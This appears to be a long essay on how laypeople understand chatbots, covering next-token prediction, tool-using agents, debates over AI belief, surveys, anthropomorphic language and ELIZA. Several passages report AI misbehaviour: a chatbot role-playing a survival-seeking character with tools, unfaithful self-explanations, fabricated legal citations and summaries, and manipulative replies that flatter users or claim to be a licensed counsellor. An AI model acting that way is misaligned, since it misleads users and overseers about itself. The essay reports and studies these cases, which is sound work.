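Bender has told TIME that people who expect a system to learn things that aren't in its training data are "expecting magic". One could defend a version of this by saying that the model only recombined known techniques. Scientific American says of another AI proof that it "just followed and combined methods humans had tried before", and quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects more "hard" problems to turn out to have easy solutions. Perhaps the 3-SAT algorithm is a recombination too. But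 if recombining can overturn an assumption that specialists relied on, the word no longer sets much of a limit. (The algorithm came from a research model, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from every chatbot.)

### Acting through tools

Engineers call a system an agent when a model's output triggers actions and the results go back into its context, repeatedly, until the task is finished. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program. The model generates a command to run the program's tests, and the software runs them and adds the error message to the context. The model then generates a code change and another command to run the tests. The user's request sets the goal, and training has made the model likely to generate steps toward it. Lin accepts that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller, although each run of the model still only predicts a token.

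These loops can be very long. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The company said the work took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, as reported in The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. Such a system is an agent in the engineers' sense, and "just autocomplete" would be a poor guide to what it might do with access to someone's files. The word "agent" fits much less well when a chatbot answers a single question from its weights.

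Calling a chatbot an agent causes trouble when people take it to mean that the chatbot has purposes or responsibilities of its own. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer false information. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible for what it wrote.

### Beliefs, feelings and a self

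The engineering doesn't settle the separate question of whether a model believes anything. Bender argues that it doesn't, because language pairs form with meaning and a model's training data consists only of form, that is, sequences of letters. Readers know both form and meaning so well that they supply the meaning themselves. Many models now also train on images, but Bender expects people to overestimate whatever link between text and image a model learns, because people do so much of the interpreting.

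*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, offers a way to use words like "believes" about chatbots without taking them literally. It describes a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. The character may know or want things, as Hamlet does, without the model doing so. The paper's example is twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not pick one at all. If the user gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

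This example doesn't apply to every chatbot, because one that writes hidden reasoning could note down an object at the start and keep to it. Shanahan and colleagues also warn that role-play can be harmful, since a chatbot with tools that plays a character fighting for survival could do the same damage as one that really wanted to survive.

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the literal reading. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question normally requires knowing something, and knowing something requires believing it, so they conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs. They reject the reply that "it's just predicting tokens" because a low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a higher-level one. A person, for example, is a collection of cells and still has beliefs. Bender would dispute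 the starting point, because in her view a model produces text that looks like an answer, and readers treat it as one.

Experiments can narrow this disagreement a little. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated patterns for Texas. When Anthropic replaced them with patterns for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model therefore combined two facts instead of reciting a stored answer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models stitch text together haphazardly. Some philosophers would count an internal state that plays this role as a belief, or at least as part of one. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They find good evidence that models represent the world internally, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act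 that beliefs and desires also require.

None of these arguments shows that a chatbot feels anything. Someone could accept Cappelen and Dever's conclusion about belief and still deny that ChatGPT has ever been sad. Asking the chatbot doesn't help much. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, which isn't what its network did. A chatbot's account of a feeling deserves at least as much doubt. It is also unclear what the self would be, since one model can serve many conversations at once, and two models can write replies in the same chat.

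### What should count as a correct answer

A survey about how chatbots work should therefore accept "it works out which words are likely to come next", as Searchlight's did, without treating every other answer as wrong. It should also name a particular product and reply, because the right answer depends on them.

| Answer | How to mark it |
|---|---|
| It builds the reply from likely next words, using patterns learned in training | Correct |
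| It learned from a huge amount of text and makes up a new reply | Correct, though less specific |
| It searches the web and writes up what it finds | Correct if this reply involved a search |
| It is an agent that uses tools to finish a task | Correct if this product does so |
| It is autocomplete, so it can only repeat what people have written | Right about the mechanism, wrong about the limit |
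| It picks a finished answer out of a database | Wrong |
| It thinks about the question and tells me what it believes | Unclear without a further question |

A person who gives the last answer may mean only that the chatbot writes out some reasoning first, as many chatbots do. They may also mean that it has convictions, which a test can't mark right or wrong because there is no agreed answer. Researchers can record that view as an opinion, separately from the knowledge score.

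Norman's standard that a mental model must be functional suggests adding questions about what a chatbot will do. Could it describe a book that doesn't exist in the same confident tone as a real one? Could it solve a problem whose solution nobody has published? Could it answer a question about the news without having searched? The answer to all three is yes for at least some current systems. A person who answers correctly has a usable idea of a chatbot, even if they call it a parrot or say that it thinks.

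## Where do these beliefs come from?

Nothing in a chat window shows a database, a script or a translation program. People who believe a chatbot uses one of these could have got the idea from older software, from the way the chatbot looks and words its replies, from what companies and journalists write, or from the chatbot's own explanations of how it works.

To show that one of these produces a belief, researchers would need to vary it at random, keep everything else the same, and ask people how the chatbot arrived at its reply. Existing studies tend to do only half of this. Experiments on interfaces and product descriptions vary the voice or the wording, but measure trust or perceived human-likeness. In interviews and focus groups, researchers ask people how a chatbot works, but have no comparison group.

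### Earlier technology

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. The participants built their theories from terms such as "machine learning", their own use of chatbots, and comparisons with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they dealt with chatbots. These discussions are good evidence of how people justify a theory but weaker evidence of where they first got it, because someone explaining a belief to a group may think of a fitting comparison on the spot.

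In the interviews described earlier, people most often compared language models to search engines, and they assumed that some features of search engines also applied to the models. Some of the students who used Copilot at King's College London suspected that companies had paid to appear in its answers, as they do in Google's results. This suspicion seems to come from the comparison with search engines, because noticing that Copilot retrieves web pages would not by itself suggest paid placement.

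The Searchlight poll also suggests that the idea comes from older technology, which regular chatbot users and other people both know. The two groups chose the database about equally often. If people mostly picked up the idea by using chatbots, regular users should have chosen it more often. But using chatbots may give some people the idea and lead others to drop it.

Older people in the same poll were more likely to think that programmers had written rules for the AI. They have spent more of their lives with rule-based software, such as telephone menus and the scripted assistants on company websites. But frequent AI users did better on this question, so the reason may be that older people have had less practice with chatbots.

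The evidence is thinnest for the belief in translation. Anyone who has used Google Translate already has an explanation for how a machine can produce Finnish, but an odd Finnish sentence that reads like English could also suggest translation by itself. Researchers recorded the Finnish students' explanation but not how the students arrived at it.

### The chat window

A chatbot's opening screen looks a lot like Google's, with an empty box for a question. When Capra and Arguello put a search engine and a chatbot side by side, four of their ten students thought the chatbot's answers were somehow linked to the search results, though they weren't. The side-by-side layout probably encouraged this belief, but all ten students saw it, so the study doesn't show what they would have thought of the chatbot alone.

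Some features of the chat window are accurate but incomplete. Copilot's message that it was "searching for vegetarian restaurants" was true, and the students who read such messages mostly understood that it searched. Many chatbots display a reply a few words at a time, so a user could conclude that the chatbot is typing like a person or, correctly, that the model generates text piece by piece.

The label "thinking" is harder to judge. It refers to a real stage, in which the model generates intermediate text before its reply, but the word suggests more than that. Researchers call this text "chain-of-thought". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Kambhampati and colleagues, who call the comparison with human thought "wishful" and argue that it creates false confidence in what models can do. This is a criticism of the term, not a test of what users conclude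 when they see the label.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested two other cues in an experiment, a voice and the word "I". 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a chatbot, and the answers were also prepared. Half of the participants only read the answers, while the other half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Within each half, some got answers that began "Here's what I found" and others got "Here's what the system found".

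After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the whole system.

| Rating | Effect of adding a voice | Effect of "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness of the system | Higher, by less than one point out of 25 | None |
| Trustworthiness of the system | None | None |
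| Accuracy of the answers | Higher | None overall; higher for medication, lower for careers |
| Risk of relying on the answers | None | None overall; lower for medication, higher for careers |
| Intention to check the answers | None overall | None overall |

Participants who found the system more human-like also found it more trustworthy, but this doesn't establish that people trust a chatbot because it seems human. The voice made the system seem slightly more human without making it seem more trustworthy overall, so the correlation may exist partly because some people give high ratings to everything. The human-likeness score also included ratings of competence and realism, and a small rise in it doesn't mean that anyone thought the system had a mind.

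Cohn and colleagues found no effect of "I", but this is weak evidence that first-person replies are harmless. The word appeared in the same opening phrase 20 times, and they suspect that participants stopped noticing it. Real chatbots use "I" throughout a conversation, including when they apologise. Both opening phrases also contained "found", which suggests a search. The researchers didn't ask participants where they thought the answers came from, and if they had, this wording would have given everyone the same hint.

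Responses to such a system also differ by generation. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared four generations, using the same two cues with 1,530 participants, in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, consistently found the system less human-like than the older generations did.

The manner of a model's replies may matter more than a pronoun. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions with language models. Warmth and an apparent grasp of the user's point of view predicted how human-like people found a model, but competence did not. This finding is also about impressions, and someone can find a chatbot warm and still think it looks up its answers.

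### Product descriptions

Critics often object when companies describe software as if it were a person. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether such language makes people trust a product. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two tools for legal advice and two shopping assistants, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one in human-like language and one in plainer language. The human-like pitches described products as knowing or deciding things, acting on their own, having "neurons", or telling users something.

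The 954 participants chose one product from each pair. One product in the pair was randomly given a human-like pitch and the other a plain one. When asked which they would trust for their own use, participants chose the product with the human-like pitch 2,544 times (51 percent) and the other 2,441 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The result was almost the same when they were asked which would give better output, at 2,529 to 2,439.

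In the first of two studies by Inie and colleagues, language about knowing and deciding seemed to be an exception, as it received 56.5 percent of the choices about personal trust. But the researchers had used it only for personal assistants and recommender systems. When they moved it to other products in the second study, its share fell to 49.8 percent. The assistants and recommenders still did better with human-like pitches, although these now used language about acting independently. The kind of product therefore seems to explain the exception better than the kind of language.

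Participants' comments come closer to beliefs about how the products work. One expected a health app called DermAI Scan to be more accurate because "it works with photos for comparison". Another preferred a vehicle because it had "both a person driving it and an AI in it", which the pitch had not mentioned. Both had read the plain versions. A few lines of description were enough for people to imagine a mechanism, even without human-like words. A few participants did not recognise the plain pitches as descriptions of AI.

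One of the researchers was Emily Bender, a prominent critic of human-like language about AI, so the team had no obvious reason to hope for this result. It hasn't ended her objections. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that such language can hide important limits of the systems and their differences from human thinking. The two positions are compatible. A description could mislead people about how a product works without making them trust it more, and the experiment measured only trust. (In an experiment with short videos, presenting chatbots as companions did affect which mental capacities people attributed to them.)

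### Research papers and the news

If companies' language matters, the language of scientists and journalists might too, and there is far more of it to study. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure how far a sentence treats software as a person. They hide the software's name and have a language model predict the missing word. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of words like "he" and "she" to the probability of words like "it".

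For the sentence "The model struggles with long questions", a language model might give "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.06 and "it" a probability of 0.02. The ratio is 3, so the score is about 1.1. A score of 0 means both are equally likely. Most sentences about software score well below 0. In one random sample the average was −3.28, which corresponds to "it" being about 27 times as likely as "he" and "she" combined.

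Cheng and colleagues applied this measure of how far a text describes technology in human terms to about 602,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, and to 13,719 news headlines about some of those papers. The abstracts' scores rose over the years, and abstracts about language models scored higher than the rest. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, but their scores didn't rise significantly.

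Anthropomorphic language has continued to rise in research papers. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, counted abstracts with at least one sentence that scored above 0 for anthropomorphism. Between January 2023 and December 2024, the share of such abstracts rose from 34 to 40 percent overall and from just over 40 to 48 percent among papers on language models.

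The score depends on how a sentence is built rather than what it claims. One high-scoring example that Cheng and colleagues list is "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". A reader who believed it would be less likely to imagine that a model has a mind. Some of the increase comes from standard technical verbs such as "learn", which are hard to avoid in machine learning papers.

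Journalists write about AI as if it had a mind less often than critics tend to assume. Digital Journal reports that researchers searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news for "AI" and "ChatGPT" paired with verbs such as "knows" and "learns". The most frequent pairing with "AI" was "AI needs", which appeared 661 times, and a phrase like "AI needs more electricity" doesn't suggest a mind. News From The States quotes Mackiewicz, one of the researchers, as saying that the pairings were rarer than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested.

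Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that 18 popular news sites published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The number of sentences describing AI as thinking, knowing or speaking rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent because overall coverage of AI grew even faster.

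Headlines about AI-generated pictures explain part of the fall. In 2022, when image generators were new, news sites kept publishing pictures of what "AI thinks" some celebrity will look like in old age. Such items made up more than a fifth of the human-like sentences before ChatGPT and less than a tenth of a sample from afterwards. Lin cites the study as evidence of a shift toward human-like language, but only the number of human-like sentences rose, while their share fell. The number may matter more for public beliefs, since an ordinary news reader would have come across human-like sentences far more often than before.

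The results also depend on what researchers count. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 45.5 percent of articles about language models present the technology as an agent, but only 8.8 percent do so in explicitly mental terms. Descriptions vary more outside the news. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) looked at public discussion of language models in health. Most of that discussion treated the models as things, most consistently in the research press, but some people on TikTok and Reddit wrote sentences like "my chatbot cares about me".

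This evidence comes from texts, not from asking readers what they believe. Journalists and researchers could even be picking up the way people already talk, rather than influencing it. Sentences that say AI "thinks" or "knows" are also an unlikely source of the most popular wrong answer in the Searchlight poll, because they suggest a mind rather than a database.

The case against particular technical words is stronger. In that poll, 21 percent of people took a "hallucination" to mean that the AI creates images in its mind. The word's everyday meaning suggests this, and nothing a chatbot does would suggest it. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, although doctors use that word for people too. "Machine learning" may mislead in a similar way. Li and colleagues found that people interpret the term when they work out how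 chatbots function, and someone who hears that a machine learns could reasonably assume it is learning from the current conversation. People learn even less from slogans such as "stochastic parrot", which spread without the arguments behind them.

### Asking the chatbot

Users can also ask a chatbot how it came up with an answer. The reply is usually fluent and specific, but it may describe a process that never took place.

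When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it reached 95 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, but its explanation described carrying the 1, as taught in schools.

The explanation is newly generated text, like any other reply. The model's training text contained many explanations of carrying the 1, written by people who add that way, so the model was very likely to produce one. None of that text described how this network adds, because nobody knew. An accurate account is possible in principle, since attention lets the model use its internal numbers from earlier in the conversation. But learning to add and learning to explain addition are separate tasks, and a model can do well at both without the explanation matching the computation.

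A single sum by an older model can't show how often such explanations are wrong. Anthropic could check this explanation only because its researchers had traced the model's computation, which users can't do. Some of what chatbots write about themselves is accurate. For example, if the product has added search results to the context, a model that writes "I searched the web" is describing text it has received. Chatbots can also explain well how language models work in general, because their training text includes many such explanations. They are much less reliable at explaining why they produced a particular reply.

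A chatbot can generate an explicit but false account of how it works, which a search box can't. The made-up page summaries in the WildChat logs are examples, and so is the reply telling Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in the Avianca case, that an invented decision could be found in legal databases. Schwartz already thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, and the reply gave him little reason to change his mind.

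People take a chatbot's explanations into account. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter in which participants estimated numbers and received advice that ChatGPT had generated beforehand. Participants gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation, or when they could request one, than when they saw only a number. They gave it less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor, so they were evidently reading the explanations. The researchers measured how much participants used the advice, but not whether participants thought the explanation described how ChatGPT had reached its number.

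## Why do people keep explaining chatbots as if they had minds?

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published a description of ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. It had no neural network, no training text and almost no information about the world, yet some users at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology treated it as if it understood them. Sixty years later, people who can explain that a chatbot predicts the next word also describe it as knowing, wanting or pretending. Researchers disagree about why.

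### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA followed rules in a file called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum did not have to give the program any facts, because such a therapist can ask about a patient's mother without knowing anything about her.

Suppose a user typed "You are very helpful". The program went through these steps:

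1. It looked for words on its list of keywords and picked the one with the highest rank.
2. It swapped "you" for "I", which gave "I are very helpful".
3. It matched this to a pattern attached to the keyword and cut out the words after "I are".
4. It put those words into a ready-made sentence and printed "What makes you think I am very helpful?"

By the same rule, "You are very triangular" would have produced "What makes you think I am very triangular?" If the program found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or went back to an earlier remark.

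In a well-known sample conversation, the user complains that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA prints her words back as a question. When she adds that he says she is depressed much of the time, ELIZA prints "I am sorry to hear you are depressed." After she agrees that she is unhappy, it prints "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy?" The sympathetic phrases were all written into the program's templates, but a reader can easily find sympathy in the replies.

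Weizenbaum described how people reacted to his program ELIZA in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a short time with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The term "ELIZA effect" now refers to the tendency to read far more understanding into a program's text than the program has.

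ELIZA itself is much better documented than people's reactions to it. Researchers found its source code in the university's archives in 2021, and in December 2024 a team ran the original program and reproduced the published conversations almost exactly. For the reactions, Weizenbaum reported anecdotes, not measurements, and the story about the secretary comes from him, not her. She knew that ELIZA was a program, and may have wanted her employer out of the room simply because she was typing about her private life. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has called her father's telling of the story arrogant because it dwells on the secretary's supposed stupidity and misses her need to express her feelings.

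The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed in the 1980s that many users avoided questions that would confuse ELIZA, apparently to keep the illusion going. Only someone who knows that a program is easily confused would do this. So there is better evidence that people who knew what ELIZA was still talked to it as if it were listening. There is little evidence for the popular story that ELIZA fooled people into believing it was human or intelligent.

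### Three explanations and what they predict

The main theories of why people describe chatbots in human terms mostly predict that a good explanation of how chatbots work won't stop them. If so, not knowing how chatbots work isn't the only cause.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* bases its experiment on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses physical causes, such as the electrical currents in a chess computer. The design stance uses what the thing is for. The intentional stance uses beliefs and goals, so a player assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and expects it to take an undefended queen, a move no player could predict from the currents.

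The same shortcut works for chatbots. Nobody can multiply out billions of weights to predict how ChatGPT will respond to a request for help with a letter to a landlord. As *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out, a user can predict the response by treating ChatGPT as a helpful and honest assistant with suitable beliefs and goals. Whether this success shows that models really have beliefs is part of the dispute described earlier. The shortcut fails when a chatbot does something such an assistant wouldn't do, such as inventing a plot when asked to summarise an unfamiliar book. If Dennett is right, people will keep using mental language after a lesson on tokens unless the lesson also helps them predict replies. It could help them predict failures like the invented plot.

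The psychology paper *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) names three causes of anthropomorphism. People know more about humans than about anything else, so human explanations come to mind first. They also want to understand and predict what is around them, and they want company. According to this theory, people who learn how a machine works gain another way to explain it and should use human explanations less. They should return to human explanations when the machine does something they can't predict. Lonely people should still see a companion in a chatbot after learning how it generates text, because that knowledge doesn't relieve their loneliness.

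Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people apply social habits to computers automatically, without believing that a computer is a person. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked the questions than when they answered on another computer or on paper, much as people are kinder when they give feedback face to face. Yet they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. If people respond to chatbots the same way, teaching them that a chatbot isn't a person would change little, because they already know that and their habits don't depend on it.

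| Explanation | Why people treat a chatbot as having a mind | What learning how it works should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | It predicts most replies well | Little, unless it leads to better predictions |
| Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo | Human explanations come to mind first, and people want to predict things and to have company | Reduce it, except where people want company |
| Nass and Moon | Social habits work without reflection | Very little, because people already know it is a machine |

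The politeness result may not have lasted. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) People may treat a technology socially only while it is new, in which case they might also get used to chatbots. But chatbots reply in fluent prose, which desktop computers of the 1990s did not, so people may not get used to them in the same way.

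Students who use ChatGPT seem to respond socially when it apologises. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates and found that an apology from ChatGPT predicted greater use the following week better than anything else they measured, including successful tasks. They attribute this to a social rule that a person who admits a fault and makes amends earns some goodwill. But the apologies may not have caused the greater use. ChatGPT tends to apologise when a user objects to a reply, and students who bother to object may be those who would have kept using it anyway.

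*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) discusses the idea that humans evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking rustling leaves for a lion is much less dangerous than the opposite mistake. This might explain a quick first impression of a chatbot, but it is less obvious why the impression would survive years of daily use in which no threat appears.

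### How much of a mind?

Two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024). The figure comes from a July 2023 survey in which the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). The two-thirds includes everyone who chose 2 or higher.

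The Live Science headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* goes too far, because it counts even a rating of 2 as a belief. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) used the same scale in a later study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, which surveyed 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. Fifty-seven percent chose a number above 1, but half of all participants chose 6 or lower.

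Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for states related to intelligence, such as knowing, planning and remembering, but only 12 for states related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. Most people therefore seem to picture something that thinks without feeling. But some people who gave high ratings may not have been attributing a mind to ChatGPT at all. It has a memory feature, so someone who rates its capacity for "memory" at 90 could be describing that feature.

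The researchers also tested whether people who attribute more of a mind to ChatGPT follow its advice more. Participants decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants. It was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as the participants themselves, so following it didn't improve their scores. When the advice differed from their own answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time.

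People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched to its advice more often. Those who credited it with more feeling switched slightly less often, and there was strong evidence against the idea that believing ChatGPT is conscious goes with following it more. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and that feelings might matter more in advice about relationships than in questions about population. The study was correlational, so it can't show that raising someone's opinion of ChatGPT's intelligence would make them follow its advice.

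### Does experience with chatbots help?

According to Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*, people who used chatbots more attributed more consciousness to them in Colombatto and Fleming's 2023 survey, the opposite of what the two had expected. In the 2024 sample, chatbot use made no clear difference once the researchers took other kinds of AI use into account. But people who more often used social apps such as Replika and Character.AI gave ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings.

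This is consistent with the idea that wanting company encourages anthropomorphism. It is just as possible that people who already see minds in software are more likely to want an AI companion, or that talking to a companion app changes how people see ChatGPT. Neither survey provides evidence that using chatbots is enough to stop people from attributing minds to them.

The metaphors people used for AI also became more human-like over this period. *From tools to thieves* (2025) analyzed how Americans completed the sentence "AI is like ..." over 12 months in 2023 and 2024. According to AIhub, they produced more than 12,000 metaphors, which the researchers sorted into 20 main types, with tool, brain and thief among the most common. Over the year, the metaphors' human-likeness scores rose by 34 percent and their warmth scores by 41 percent. Angela Lee, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025)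 that people were starting to see AI less as a computer or search engine and more as a friendly, human-like assistant. They had also come to trust AI more while rating it less competent.

These percentages describe changes in scores, not in the number of people who think AI has a mind. A language model estimated human-likeness from the wording, using the same method as the earlier study of research abstracts. "Thief" is a human word, but someone who writes it may be complaining that AI companies took artists' work rather than making a claim about what happens inside a model. Average consciousness ratings were lower in Colombatto's 2024 sample than in the 2023 one (21.5 against 25.6), though the researchers suspect that the samples differed. People could also have come to see AI as a warmer assistant without thinking it more conscious.

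Knowledge seems to matter more when a chatbot misbehaves. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people interact with ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave replies that made no sense, and then interviewed them. People with computing or chatbot experience took these replies for errors, while novices thought ChatGPT was acting on its own. The novices' explanations are informative because the intentional stance had just led them to a wrong prediction, since a polite assistant wouldn't suddenly write nonsense. Someone who used the stance only for its predictions might have dropped it, but the replies instead changed what kind of being people thought they were dealing with. ChatGPT had seemed soothing and polite, and now it seemed either an unfamiliar "alien" or something human-like and possibly hostile.

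This is close to what Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo would predict. People wanted to explain unpredictable behaviour, and those who had no other kind of explanation used a human one. But the study was small and compared people who already differed in many ways. The computing graduates may also have given the answer they thought would sound respectable in an interview about AI.

Technical knowledge doesn't always stop people from attributing minds to chatbots. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* mentions the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that LaMDA, the company's internal chatbot, was sentient. Google and scientists rejected the claim. One case doesn't show how common this is among experts, but the engineer plainly knew that LaMDA was a language model.

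### Two explanations at once

Many people use mechanical and human explanations together. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 34 mostly young people each compared pairs of chatbot replies in 11 scenarios. One reply in each pair was manipulative, for example by flattering the user or claiming that the chatbot was a licensed counsellor. Some participants thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that the model had no inner states but still described its replies in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment.

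One participant complained that a model was "hallucinating", which is a technical term, and then attributed a motive to it by saying it was "making things up to look authoritative".

Shi and colleagues give no numbers for the three groups, so the study can't show how common such mixtures are. The interviewers also asked whether a reply felt manipulative or deceptive and who was responsible, and it is hard to discuss deception without mentioning intentions. In the scenario with the false counsellor, 22 people blamed the company and 8 the model. When the chatbot listed academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Because blame shifted so much between scenarios, these answers don't seem to reflect a settled view about whether models have minds.

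Research on how people learn science helps explain why someone can learn a new account and go on using the old one. Experiments on conceptual change, the move from one theory of a subject to another, suggest that the old theory often survives alongside the new one. *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2012) reports an experiment in which 150 college students judged 200 statements as true or false as fast as they could. Childhood intuition and science agree on some of the statements, such as "The Moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the Sun". In all ten subjects tested, students were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted, apparently because they had to overrule the intuition each time even though they knew the science.

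Something similar may happen to people who have learned about tokens. With time to think, they say that the model predicts text, but when a chatbot flatters them in the middle of a task, they first explain it as if it had a mind. This is an inference from subjects like astronomy and genetics, since Shtulman and Valcarcel didn't test beliefs about language models. The comparison is also imperfect, because people who use both explanations of a chatbot may not be contradicting themselves. The Sun can't orbit the Earth if the Earth orbits the Sun, but a system could predict tokens and also have something like beliefs, as Cappelen and Dever argue.

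People may also overestimate how well they understand the mechanism. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) had participants rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people can recognise a zip's parts and use it, and they mistake this for knowing how it works.

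"It predicts the next word" is true and easy to remember, but it can seem to explain more than it does. It applies equally to every reply, so it can't explain any particular one. Suppose a user complains about a wrong date and the chatbot apologises. Someone who knows only the slogan can't say why it apologised instead of making a joke. "It realised it was wrong" gives a reason, and correctly predicts that a corrected date will follow. A mechanical explanation at the same level of detail is that the complaint is now in the context, and that both human writing and fine-tuning make an apology likely after a complaint. This explains the apology just as well, and it also covers cases where "it realised it was wrong" fails, such as when the chatbot apologises for a date that was right.

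### Is it only shorthand?

One objection is that this language needs no explanation, because people don't mean it literally. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage described parts of his calculating machines in psychological terms, which he said were convenient, though he meant only mechanical action. A programmer who says "it thinks the file is missing" is likewise not claiming that the program has a mind.

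One experiment fits this objection fairly well. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American participants seven or eight pages to read about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The human-like wording made no substantial difference to how their answers changed. The answers of a separate group, who read warnings about the dangers of AI, did shift, so the questions could detect a change.

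Readers may have taken "think" to mean something mechanical without noticing. People who already believed that AI thinks would also have had no reason to change their answers. Hou and colleagues asked for opinions about AI's effects, not about whether it has a mind, and they don't rule out that years of such language could have an effect that one session doesn't.

Asking people whether they mean it literally only partly solves the problem. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they agree don't have them. That could be shorthand, or a habit of the kind Nass and Moon described. What people report can also differ from what they do. In the 2024 study of advice, participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported more general trust in its advice but didn't follow it more often.

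A better test is to ask what people expect to happen next. Two people can use the same sentence and expect different things:

| Remark about a chatbot | Expectation if it is shorthand | Expectation if it is literal |
|---|---|---|
| "It knows when *Frankenstein* came out" | It will usually give 1818, but could give another year on another try | It will give the same year each time, or admit that it has forgotten |
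| "It was sorry about the mistake" | It may make the same mistake in a new chat | It will try not to do it again |
| "It wants me to keep talking" | The company's design or training favours long conversations | It will mind if the user leaves |

A test of whether people expect a correction to carry over to the next chat should use a chatbot with its memory feature switched off. With memory on, the correction might carry over, and someone who expects this could be right because of how the feature works.

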